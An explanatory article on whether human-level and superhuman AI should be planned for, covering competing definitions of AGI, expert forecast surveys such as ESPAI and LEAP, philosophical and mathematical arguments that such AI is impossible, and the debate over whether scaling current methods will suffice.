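# Should human-level and superhuman AI be planned for? Feasibility, expert timelines and long-term outcomes

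## What would count as human-level or superhuman machine intelligence?

Human-level machine intelligence means computer systems that can do the full range of human intellectual work at least as well as people. Superhuman machine intelligence means systems that do it far better. Both ideas were speculative for most of the seventy-odd years since Alan Turing asked whether machines could think. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), now describes human-level AI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organizations. Governments, companies and researchers have to decide whether to prepare for such machines without knowing when or whether they will arrive. People disagree about that decision partly over facts and partly because they use one word for several different things.

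The question matters in December 2026 because some of the people closest to the technology think AI has already reached human level. In September Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said that for him personally "we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that artificial general intelligence had arrived. Neither man named a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out. Academics also disagree. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a commentary in *Nature* whose four authors hold that today's systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. The typical expert on one large forecasting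 panel expects artificial general intelligence around the middle of the century.

### Terms and definitions

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the most loosely defined of the terms. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, traces it to a small community of researchers who held on to the idea of thinking machines through the 1990s, when most of their colleagues thought it cranky. They used "general" as the opposite of "narrow", so it refers to the range of tasks a machine can do, regardless of how well it does them. A pocket calculator is narrow, even though it is superhuman at arithmetic. The first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, counted as general despite being barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI therefore arrived with language models years ago.

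Most other definitions require skill as well as breadth, but they set different standards. OpenAI's definition, one of four that Todd compares in *Do we already have AGI?*, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, uses a well-educated adult as the standard and scores machines on ten cognitive abilities. GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 57%. Genewein and colleagues set the standard at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks.

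Surveys need tighter wording, because respondents' dates can't be compared if each has a different event in mind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the two definitions used in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among authors at leading AI venues. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines, without human help, can do "every task" better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when, for any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than people. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Its own definition of AGI appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters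 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| | HLMI (ESPAI) | FAOL (ESPAI) | AGI (LEAP, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that counts | Every task | Every occupation | Every primarily non-physical occupation |
| Share the machine must master | All of it | All of it | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation |
| Human standard | Human workers | Human workers | The 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 performance |
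| Cost | Below the human cost | Below the human cost | Up to five times the human cost |
| Availability | Feasible; nobody need have adopted it | Feasible; nobody need have adopted it | On the market |

HLMI is well above human level, although it features in debates about "human-level" AI. Even the machine's weakest skill has to meet the standard, so most of its skills will be far above it. Achieving HLMI should also achieve FAOL, or nearly so, since an occupation is largely a set of tasks. Respondents nonetheless dated FAOL about 70 years later, a gap that Grace and colleagues could not explain. LEAP's definition is stricter about skill but more lenient about almost everything else. A machine could satisfy it while costing several times the wage of the person it outperforms, and many employers would then keep the person.

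The usual starting point for defining superintelligence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), of an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains". This excludes a program such as AlphaGo, which beats everyone at one board game. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar. Their superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. ESPAI's definition, recorded in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), is machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions", where "vastly cheaper" is enough to count as vastly better. Machine workers of ordinary ability would therefore qualify if they cost almost nothing, though they would fall far short of Bostrom's definition.

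*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects the whole approach. It argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ enormously in ability, schooling and access to tools, and that humans are not general in any formal sense, because they are adapted to a narrow range of tasks. The first objection can be met in practice by stipulating a reference point, as LEAP does with its 90th-percentile professional of 2025. The second is fair as mathematics, but it matters less to someone who wants to know whether machines could replace an accountant, since comparing machines with people requires no theory of intelligence. Measurement is a harder problem. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that the field still has no clear framework for tracking how close it is to AGI.

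### One system, several verdicts

A system might prove research-level theorems but be unable to run a household or hold a job for a year. Both traits already exist, though in different systems. According to figures AGI Society collected, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Todd judged in early 2026 that AI was still worse than almost anyone at tasks such as organizing a contractor to decorate a bathroom.

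The example for the job half is a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes how the startup Andon Labs put Mona, an AI agent built on Google's Gemini, in charge of the business and gave it $21,000. Mona set up the electricity and internet, advertised for staff and secured a permit for outdoor seating. Then it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and on some days it missed the deadline for ordering bread. A member of Andon Labs' staff attributed these mistakes to the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, because Mona had no record of old orders that had dropped out of it. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days.

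Many cafés with human managers lose money, so the losses alone prove little. Mona's memory lapses are better evidence, and another AI manager had a similar lapse. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, which manages a store in San Francisco, dismissed a worker who had been late to 17 of 23 shifts only after being reminded of the attendance rules it had written itself.

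Suppose one system had both the mathematical ability and the memory lapses. Agüera y Arcas would already call it AGI. It would probably also pass the median-human standard of Genewein and colleagues, because a system that must handle only "most" cognitive tasks can still be weak at long jobs. OpenAI's wording is ambiguous, but Todd reads it as requiring that employers prefer the machine for almost any job, and on that reading the system would fail. It would also fail LEAP's test, which must be met in every desk occupation, because in some of them, such as project management, keeping track of things over months is much more than a tenth of the work. METR, a nonprofit evaluator of AI systems, has published a document that explicitly rules the system out by requiring AGI to handle "complex, months-long projects". The system would not qualify as HLMI or FAOL either.

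Suppose next that engineers repair the memory, so that the system can hold any desk job for years but still cannot cook dinner or wire a house. If it is on sale and cheap enough to run, it now meets LEAP's definition. It still fails ESPAI's definition of HLMI, because "every task" includes physical ones. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also uses the label HLMI, but for AI that beats humans at every *cognitive* task. The repaired system could meet that definition. The participants' median year of 2030 is therefore for a different event from the one in ESPAI.

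It is also unclear whether the software around a model counts as part of the system being judged. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the organizers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Some people conclude that the raw intelligence already exists and only the surrounding software is missing. Todd responds that the software is a large part of the challenge, and that AGI does not exist until someone has built it.

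### Capability, deployment and transformation

A forecast can also go wrong by confusing capability, deployment and transformation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy institute RAND, treats these as separate events. Capability exists when a system can first do a task, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment comes when widely used products and workflows include it. Transformation begins when it measurably changes productivity, labor markets, national security or geopolitics. A computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says "no major effect on jobs until 2045" may both be right, because they are forecasting different events.

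The gaps can be long. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI has to follow this pattern, since software spreads through existing networks (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough system might help with its own adoption. The gaps could also widen if a developer kept its best system in-house for legal or strategic reasons.

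HLMI and FAOL both belong to the first stage, because ESPAI's instruction is "Think feasibility, not adoption". LEAP's AGI has to be on the market, which puts it at the start of the second stage. "Transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, belongs to the third. A system might reach that stage without being general, for example by being excellent at scientific research but poor at most other jobs. Specialists also confuse these stages. Sarma and colleagues write in their own summary that FAOL requires economic deployment, which contradicts the survey's wording, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some of their respondents read FAOL the same way.

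Which stage matters depends on the decision. A model that could help someone build a weapon is dangerous from the day it exists, so safety and security measures have to be based on what models can do. Policy on schools and retraining can respond to changes in the labor market, which leaves more time to watch and adjust.

### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive, and a useful one spreads probability over many years. A forecaster whose 10%, 50% and 90% years are 2030, 2050 and 2120 sees a 10% chance of arrival by 2030, 40% between 2030 and 2050, 40% between 2050 and 2120, and 10% later or never. The median, 2050, is the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, rather than a prediction that it will happen that year. When the distribution has a long right tail, the single most likely year is usually well before the median.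 Arrival in 2035 would not show that the forecast was wrong. A second forecaster with the same median but a range of 2045 to 2055 has much less reason to hurry, because they think arrival before 2045 is unlikely.

ESPAI asks some respondents to give a year for each of those three probabilities and asks others to give a probability for each of three fixed years. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and average the curves. The average gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. It combines each respondent's uncertainty with the disagreement between respondents. If half the respondents were sure HLMI would arrive in 2030 and the other half were sure it would arrive in 2100, the average would show a 50% chance by 2060, even though no respondent would have given that forecast.

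Conditions attached to the question matter just as much. ESPAI's HLMI question assumes that science continues without major disruption. The median LEAP expert gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, *only if it does*, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median in the late 2050s, several years after the headline date of 2050. These figures are approximate, because multiplying medians from separate questions doesn't necessarily give the median overall forecast. LEAP's question is also about when more than half of its panelists will *agree* that AGI exists, which could be years after it is built.

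Genewein and colleagues add that when progress may be exponential or faster, small differences in assumptions lead to enormous differences in outcome, and the median may be of little use to a decision-maker. The early part of the curve is often more useful because it shows how much probability falls within the time needed to prepare.

### Planning for something without expecting it

A planning target is a possible future, not necessarily the likeliest, that someone takes seriously enough to spend money, research or political effort preparing for. A "hundred-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any one year, so the chance of at least one during a thirty-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. A homeowner on the flood plain will probably stay dry but still has good reason to buy insurance. The 20% chance by 2039 that LEAP's figures imply is not far below that 26%.

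The 26% is based on records of past floods, but the 20% is a judgment, because there are no past AGIs to count. Pandemics are a closer comparison. A health ministry cannot know when the next one will come or which pathogen will cause it, but it can stock masks and keep laboratories ready for a range of diseases. Sarma and colleagues note that defense planners similarly prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible, its consequences would be grave and a response takes time to organize.

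Someone can also expect AGI without planning for it. They might be confident that it will come by 2035 but think that nothing anyone could do beforehand would help.

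## Is human-level machine intelligence possible in principle?

If human-level machines were impossible, nobody would need to plan for them. Some philosophers, mathematicians and cognitive scientists have argued that such machines are impossible, for largely unrelated reasons. Most of these critics accept that the brain is a physical object, but some doubt that anyone could build another object that does what the brain does, and others doubt that such an object would have a mind.

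### Turing's test and his critics

The modern debate starts with Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to answer, so he replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. He expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

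Turing's optimism about machine intelligence rested on the mathematical fact that a single digital computer, given enough memory and the right program, can imitate any other machine that moves between distinct states according to fixed rules. If such a machine could produce human conversation, engineers would need a new program rather than a new kind of device.

Most of the paper answers objections. Some are dated, such as the worry that telepathy would give the human player an advantage, which Turing took seriously enough to propose a telepathy-proof room. Others still come up. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Turing replied that machines often surprised him, and that the teacher of a learning machine would often not know what was going on inside it. Other critics listed things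 they believed no machine would ever do, such as enjoy strawberries and cream or learn from experience. Turing thought they were generalizing from the machines they had seen, which were small and built for narrow purposes. Another objection was that the nervous system is continuous and a computer is not. Turing answered that a computer can approximate a continuous machine closely enough that the interrogator could not tell them apart.

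Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments. Knocking down objections shows only that nobody has proved thinking machines impossible.

### Arguments from the brain and from evolution

The philosopher David Chalmers supplied two positive arguments sixty years later. The emulation argument in Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
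2. People will be able to emulate that machine, which means building a system that reproduces its workings closely enough to behave in the same way.
3. An emulation of the brain would be a human-level AI.

It follows that human-level AI will exist unless something prevents it, such as a catastrophe or a decision not to build it. Chalmers expected this to happen within centuries, so the argument doesn't help predict when it will arrive.

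The first premise is only that the brain's behavior results from its parts interacting according to physical laws. Neuroscientists have found nothing that suggests otherwise. The second premise is much more demanding, and Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, described what it would require. Someone would have to scan a brain in fine detail, infer from the scan what each component does, and run the resulting model on a computer. The most important assumption in this roadmap is that some intermediate level of detail is enough. A weather model does not track individual molecules, because the large-scale behavior of air doesn't depend on what each one does. If the brain is similar, a model of its neurons and their connections would reproduce thought without modeling every atom. The components at that level must also be simple enough to understand, and some present or future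 computer must be fast enough to simulate them all.

Computing speed is no longer the obvious obstacle. The roadmap's estimates ran from about 10¹⁸ operations per second, if a model of neurons exchanging electrical pulses is enough, to about 10²⁵ if the chemistry inside each cell matters too. Supercomputers reached the lower figure in 2022. Scanning is much further behind. In 2024 researchers published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what determines how each neuron responds.

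Brain emulation matters to the argument even if nobody ever attempts it, because an engineer could in principle copy a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence. Anyone who thinks human-level machine intelligence is impossible therefore has to explain why even a copy would fail.

Chalmers's other argument starts from evolution, which produced human-level intelligence without foresight or understanding. Engineers have both, so they should eventually be able to do the same. The argument is weak on how long this would take, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years and a planet full of animals, and may also have been extraordinarily lucky. However rarely intelligence evolves, only beings in places where it did can ask how it happened, so human existence is little evidence of how difficult the process was. It does show that matter, energy and time are enough to produce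 intelligence.

### Gödel's theorem

In 1961, the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued against the premise that the mind is a machine. His argument still has supporters. *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) ranks it as the most mathematically rigorous case against computational theories of mind.

Lucas relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Gödel showed that for any consistent set of axioms and rules that a machine could apply and that covers basic arithmetic, one can construct a statement G that is true but that the system cannot prove. Roughly, G means "this system cannot prove this statement". Lucas concluded that no machine can be equivalent to a human mind. The mathematics that a machine can prove corresponds to some such system, so there is a G that it cannot prove. But a person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, and so can do something the machine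 cannot.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out the flaw in this argument. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, you would have to know that the system is consistent, and nobody could tell by inspection whether a system as complicated as a human mathematician's brain is consistent. Turing had already answered an early version of the argument in 1950, writing that nobody had shown that human intellect is free of the same limits and that people often give wrong answers themselves.

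The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 with a different conclusion. He accepts that the brain is physical but thinks it uses some process that no digital computer can simulate. Guerzhoy (2026) observes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Penrose can accept that thought is a form of computation, as long as it is not the form that ordinary computers carry out. He therefore rejects only the premise about emulation, and only for digital computers. Chalmers notes that if the brain is a mechanism of any kind, people could still build an artificial one, which in Penrose's case would use the same physical process as the brain.

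Even a sound version of the argument would have little bearing on useful work. It would put beyond a machine's reach statements that mathematicians construct to prove a point about provability, and very few jobs involve them. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect FrontierMath score shows how much difficult mathematics a machine can do despite Gödel's theorem, though it does not refute Lucas.

### Skill and understanding

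In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the Berkeley philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the idea that intelligence consists of following rules, arguing that experts mostly do not work that way. A chess master looks at the board and sees where the danger lies. A rulebook for the same skill would need further rules about when each rule applies, then rules about those, without end. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they have bodies, needs and a lifetime of practice in dealing with things, none of which takes the form of a list of facts.

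Dreyfus was largely right about the AI of his day, which consisted of hand-written facts and rules. Decades of effort to write down common sense in that form did not give machines common sense. But his argument does not contradict the premises of the emulation argument, since a copied brain would have its skills in the same unwritten form as the original. His argument is also weaker against neural networks, which learn patterns from examples without anyone having put those patterns into words. Dreyfus later acknowledged this difference, though he doubted that a network without something like a human body and human needs would generalize as people do. If he was right, this would limit physical and social skills most, and LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical skills.

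John Searle's Chinese Room, published in 1980, is the most famous argument against thinking machines. It concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, though many people take it for an argument that thinking machines cannot be built. Searle imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out whatever the book prescribes and passes back answers that a native speaker would accept, without understanding the questions or the answers. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position.

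The usual reply is that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese even though the man does not. Searle answered that he could memorize the book and still not understand a word. Philosophers have argued about this for more than forty years, and the outcome matters for whether a machine could have experiences or deserve moral consideration. It matters much less for planning, because a machine that translates well enough can take a translator's work whether or not it understands Chinese. The thought experiment assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker, and the survey definitions of human-level AI require only performance. Chalmers likewise stipulates that AI be judged by behavior. Searle also accepted that the brain is a machine, and Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes him as calling "our bodies with our brains" machines.

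### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that machines cannot match human performance. They accept that the brain is entirely material, and even that a computer could run an adequate model of it if anyone had one, but they deny that anyone could ever obtain such a model. They class people and their surroundings as "complex systems", meaning that their parts depend on one another, they never settle into equilibrium, and the range of states they can be in keeps changing. They argue that mathematics can model such systems only partially, and that a computer can do nothing without a mathematical model.

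The formal part of the case concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process, a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. Averaged over all possible players, wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a typical player who keeps going loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949, so the average is a very poor guide to what will happen to an individual player.

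Machine learning has a related weakness. A low error rate on training data predicts a low error rate later only if the later data come from the same distribution. Human life keeps producing situations from a different distribution, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no amount of training can guarantee good performance.

That is true, but a method can work without a guarantee. People also learn from a limited past and have no guarantee about the future. Landgrebe and Smith reply that brains can respond adequately to new situations without any preparation, and that this ability is what intelligence is. But they also hold that the brain is material, so some physical mechanism must produce this ability, and they do not show that only living tissue can have it. Non-ergodicity alone also does not put a process beyond mathematics, because a few lines of code simulate the gamble perfectly. They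 warn that real complex systems are not so simple. That may well be so, but then their argument has to rest on complexity rather than non-ergodicity.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that emulation would require the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody could measure. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap assumes that a coarser level of detail will be enough. This is the main point of disagreement, and it is empirical. Landgrebe and Smith point out that even partial disturbances, such as intoxication, impair the brain. Yet people often still think clearly after losing many neurons to age or injury, which would be surprising if every detail mattered. Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events and could not predict an open environment. But an emulated accountant would not have to predict the world any better than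 the original accountant did.

Rapaport, a computer scientist who replied to the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book, thinks they confuse the claim that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems fully with the claim that no future mathematics could do it. Their evidence supports the first claim, but their conclusion depends on the second. Turing showed that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop, by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that one could. Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof, and at one point they rely on the pessimism of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport also objects that they set the standard too high, since they want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, and human drivers are not.

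Their theory predicts that machines will fail tests made of new material, because they cannot cope with sequences absent from their training data. ARC-AGI-3 is such a test, and Astra came close to a perfect score on it once an adapter preserved its reasoning. The theory would not lead us to expect this result, although a benchmark is much tidier than real work.

### The intractability proof

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, also accept that thought may be computation and that human-level machines are possible in principle. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. What they claim to have proved is that nobody could produce such a machine by learning from data, because the search would take an astronomical amount of time.

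Their proof uses a standard technique from computer science. To show that a new problem is hard, one shows that a fast solution to it would also give a fast solution to a problem already known to be hard. "Fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, *n*. A method that needed 2ⁿ steps would not count. At a billion steps a second, it would take about 40 trillion years when *n* is 100.

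1. **The engineer's resources.** An imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, can draw examples of situations paired with what people do in them. The data contain no errors. Ingenia may use any learning method, present or future, and some program that behaves like a person does exist.
2. **The engineer's task.** Ingenia must find a program, no longer than a set limit, that picks human-like behavior slightly more often than chance would. If people might do any of 5 things in a situation, out of 100 possible behaviors, chance is 5%. The method doesn't even have to succeed every time.
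3. **A problem already known to be hard.** In a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver sees strings of *n* binary digits, each labeled 0 or 1. The puzzle comes with a promise. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable.
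4. **The connection.** Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could feed it the puzzle's strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviors", and then test the resulting program on new strings. If it beat chance, the labels would have a pattern. If repeated attempts all failed, they almost certainly would not. That would be a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which Hirahara had ruled out. So Ingenia has no fast method.

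van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which seems human in casual tests but goes wrong in an enormous number of situations. Building the mind piece by piece would not help, in their view, since a fast way to build and assemble the pieces would be a fast way to build the whole.

The proof depends on conjectures about computation, chiefly P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP, and few of the proof's critics would want to base their argument on its being false.

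The more serious dispute concerns the data. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that "situations and behaviors" changes meaning during the proof. It first means what people actually do, but in the connection to Perfect-vs-Chance it means any data that a computer could efficiently generate, including labels scrambled by a cryptographic code. Human behavior is far more orderly than that. A person's chess moves obey the rules of chess, for example, and the scenes people react to have the regular structure of natural images. A method might therefore learn human behavior well without solving Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there would be no contradiction. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn *every* pattern that looks learnable, but computer scientists have known something close to that since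 1984.

Guerzhoy illustrates the mistake by replacing human behavior in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. With no other change, the proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, yet neural networks have done so since 2012. The same kind of substitution would "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

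Such theorems can imply little about practice. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 proof that training a network with just two hidden units and one output unit is intractable in the worst case. Yet engineers now routinely train networks with billions of connections, because the cases they meet are not the worst ones and they choose designs that suit their data.

To repair the proof, someone would need a mathematical description of human behavior and a demonstration that this behavior is hard to learn. One possible route is that people can carry out algorithms, and some algorithms scramble their inputs beyond recovery. Guerzhoy replies that people have little working memory and usually carry out such algorithms on paper, and that learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that the real task must be harder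 than Ingenia's, because real data are messy. That would follow if they had only simplified the problem, but they also made it harder by requiring the method to work on arbitrary data. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behavior is feasible to learn. A version of his reply has since appeared in the journal that published the original proof.

Even a repaired proof would not rule out other routes to human-level AI, because it concerns only a learner that sees nothing but examples of behavior. Someone emulating a brain would also have the brain itself to work from, and evolution did not learn from recordings of people. In his later paper, Guerzhoy uses evolution to argue against the broader claim that no physical process could feasibly produce human-level language. If that were true, he argues, either P = NP or life on Earth benefited from an exponentially unlikely accident. The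 proof also concerns imitating human behavior, which employers seldom need and which chess programs do not do when they beat every human player.

### What would justify not planning?

An argument for ignoring human-level AI would have to show that machines cannot reach human-level *performance* by any route people might realistically take. It would also have to address systems that fall short of AGI but could still transform society.

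Above all, an argument that AGI is impossible would have to be almost certainly right to justify not planning for it. Suppose someone starts with the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 that the LEAP experts' answers imply, and becomes 80% sure that Landgrebe and Smith have proved it impossible. Their estimate should fall to 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. That is about the chance of a hundred-year flood in the next four years, and people insure their houses against less likely events. If they were 99.9% sure, their estimate would fall to 0.02%, and they could reasonably spend the planning money on something else. None of the published arguments justifies close to that much confidence.

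## Can today's methods reach human level?

Human-level AI could be possible in principle but beyond current methods. The leading laboratories all follow roughly the same approach. They train a large neural network to predict text and other data, train it further by trial and reward, and connect it to software tools. Some researchers think scaling up this approach will be enough, in which case the arrival date depends mainly on money and computer chips. Others think the approach lacks something essential. If they are right, the date depends on a discovery that might come next year or in fifty years.

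### The case for scaling

A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the word that actually does. Engineers measure the remaining error as the "loss", the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct word. A loss of 2.0 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely words, because e² ≈ 7.4.

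Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a model's prediction error, or loss, falls along a smooth curve as models, data and computing power grow. When engineers divide computation well between a bigger model and more data, loss is proportional to *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁵, where *C* is the amount of computation. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by about 0.89. A loss of 2.0 would fall to 1.78, which is like choosing among six words instead of seven.

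Each such improvement takes ten times as much money as the last, which looks like a poor return. But some of the trends held while the quantities grew more than ten-million-fold, so a company could estimate what an expensive training run would achieve before paying for it. Sarma and colleagues count this regularity among the few inputs to AGI forecasts that have real predictive value.

The curve predicts a model's loss, but not how low that loss must go before the model can write a working program or run a shop. The case for scaling therefore also depends on the observation that useful abilities have kept appearing as loss has fallen.

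Since 2024 the laboratories have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic checker marks each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers. The model can also use tools to run code, search for information and keep notes.

Supporters expect gains in one area to spread to others. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's models, to improve machine translation, but it also proved good at generating images. Researchers first developed reasoning models on high-school mathematics and simple coding problems, and people now use them for many other tasks.

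### What the critics think is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said repeatedly in 2025 that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI. He then left Meta to found a company pursuing an alternative. He thinks the models lack a "world model", an internal simulation that predicts the results of actions, and he told *MIT Technology Review* in January 2026 that they cannot truly reason or plan without one. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, at two megabytes a second over 16,000 waking hours. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, and most of it shows how physical things behave, which people seldom write down.

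François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks, argues that enough training data can produce almost any skill, whereas intelligence is how efficiently someone learns a skill they were not prepared for. When he launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, the leading reasoning models scored in the low single digits on puzzles that ordinary people could solve. He has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

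The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's main complaint is that current systems are unreliable. He argued in the *New York Times* in September 2025 that scaling alone would not lead to AGI and that systems need built-in knowledge and explicit models of the world. In 2026 he, Quattrociocchi and Capraro replied to the claim that AGI had arrived, objecting that high scores don't carry over to messy situations. Stuart Russell of Berkeley thinks this happens because current networks represent concepts piecemeal, with gaps. He told Live Science, in *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, that this is also why ordinary players can easily beat "superhuman" Go programs.

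Another objection is that the models do not learn on the job. The strengths of a model's internal connections normally stop changing when training ends. After that, it can rely only on its notes and the text that fits in its context window, which is why Mona, the AI café manager in Stockholm, forgot its old orders. A human manager would remember ordering 3,000 unneeded gloves for years afterward. Yejin Choi, a critic of scaling laws, works on this problem, known as continual learning. She took part in the Davos panel that Digital Watch summarizes in *Next Phase of Intelligence*.

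Finally, reinforcement learning needs a way to tell which attempts to reward. A computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds, but no program can mark a business plan that way. Some work in mathematics is also hard to judge. When Patel interviewed Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, they discussed how it can take a century to find out whether a new concept was a good one.

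### The AAAI survey of 2025

Many researchers shared these doubts. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the conclusions of a panel of 24 experienced researchers together with a survey of 475 people. According to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

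AAAI (2025) reports that 67% of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and that about a fifth were students. Most of them therefore did not train the largest models, but they also had less reason to exaggerate what the technology can do. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% is probably a share of those who chose AGI, not of all 475.

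The question had no date and respondents didn't have to give a probability, so one person's "unlikely" may mean 5% and another's 30%. It also didn't define "current approaches", which a respondent might have taken to mean only bigger models, or also reinforcement learning and tools. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds that the field had no agreed definition of AGI or test for it. Someone who expected AGI by 2030 from today's methods plus one new idea could honestly have answered "very unlikely".

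So the 76% doubted one route to AGI, which is a much weaker view than thinking AGI is remote. Answers to another question support this reading. The Decoder reports that 82% wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop. If the same people answered both questions, at least 58% doubted scaling and also wanted public control of such AGI.

### What happened next

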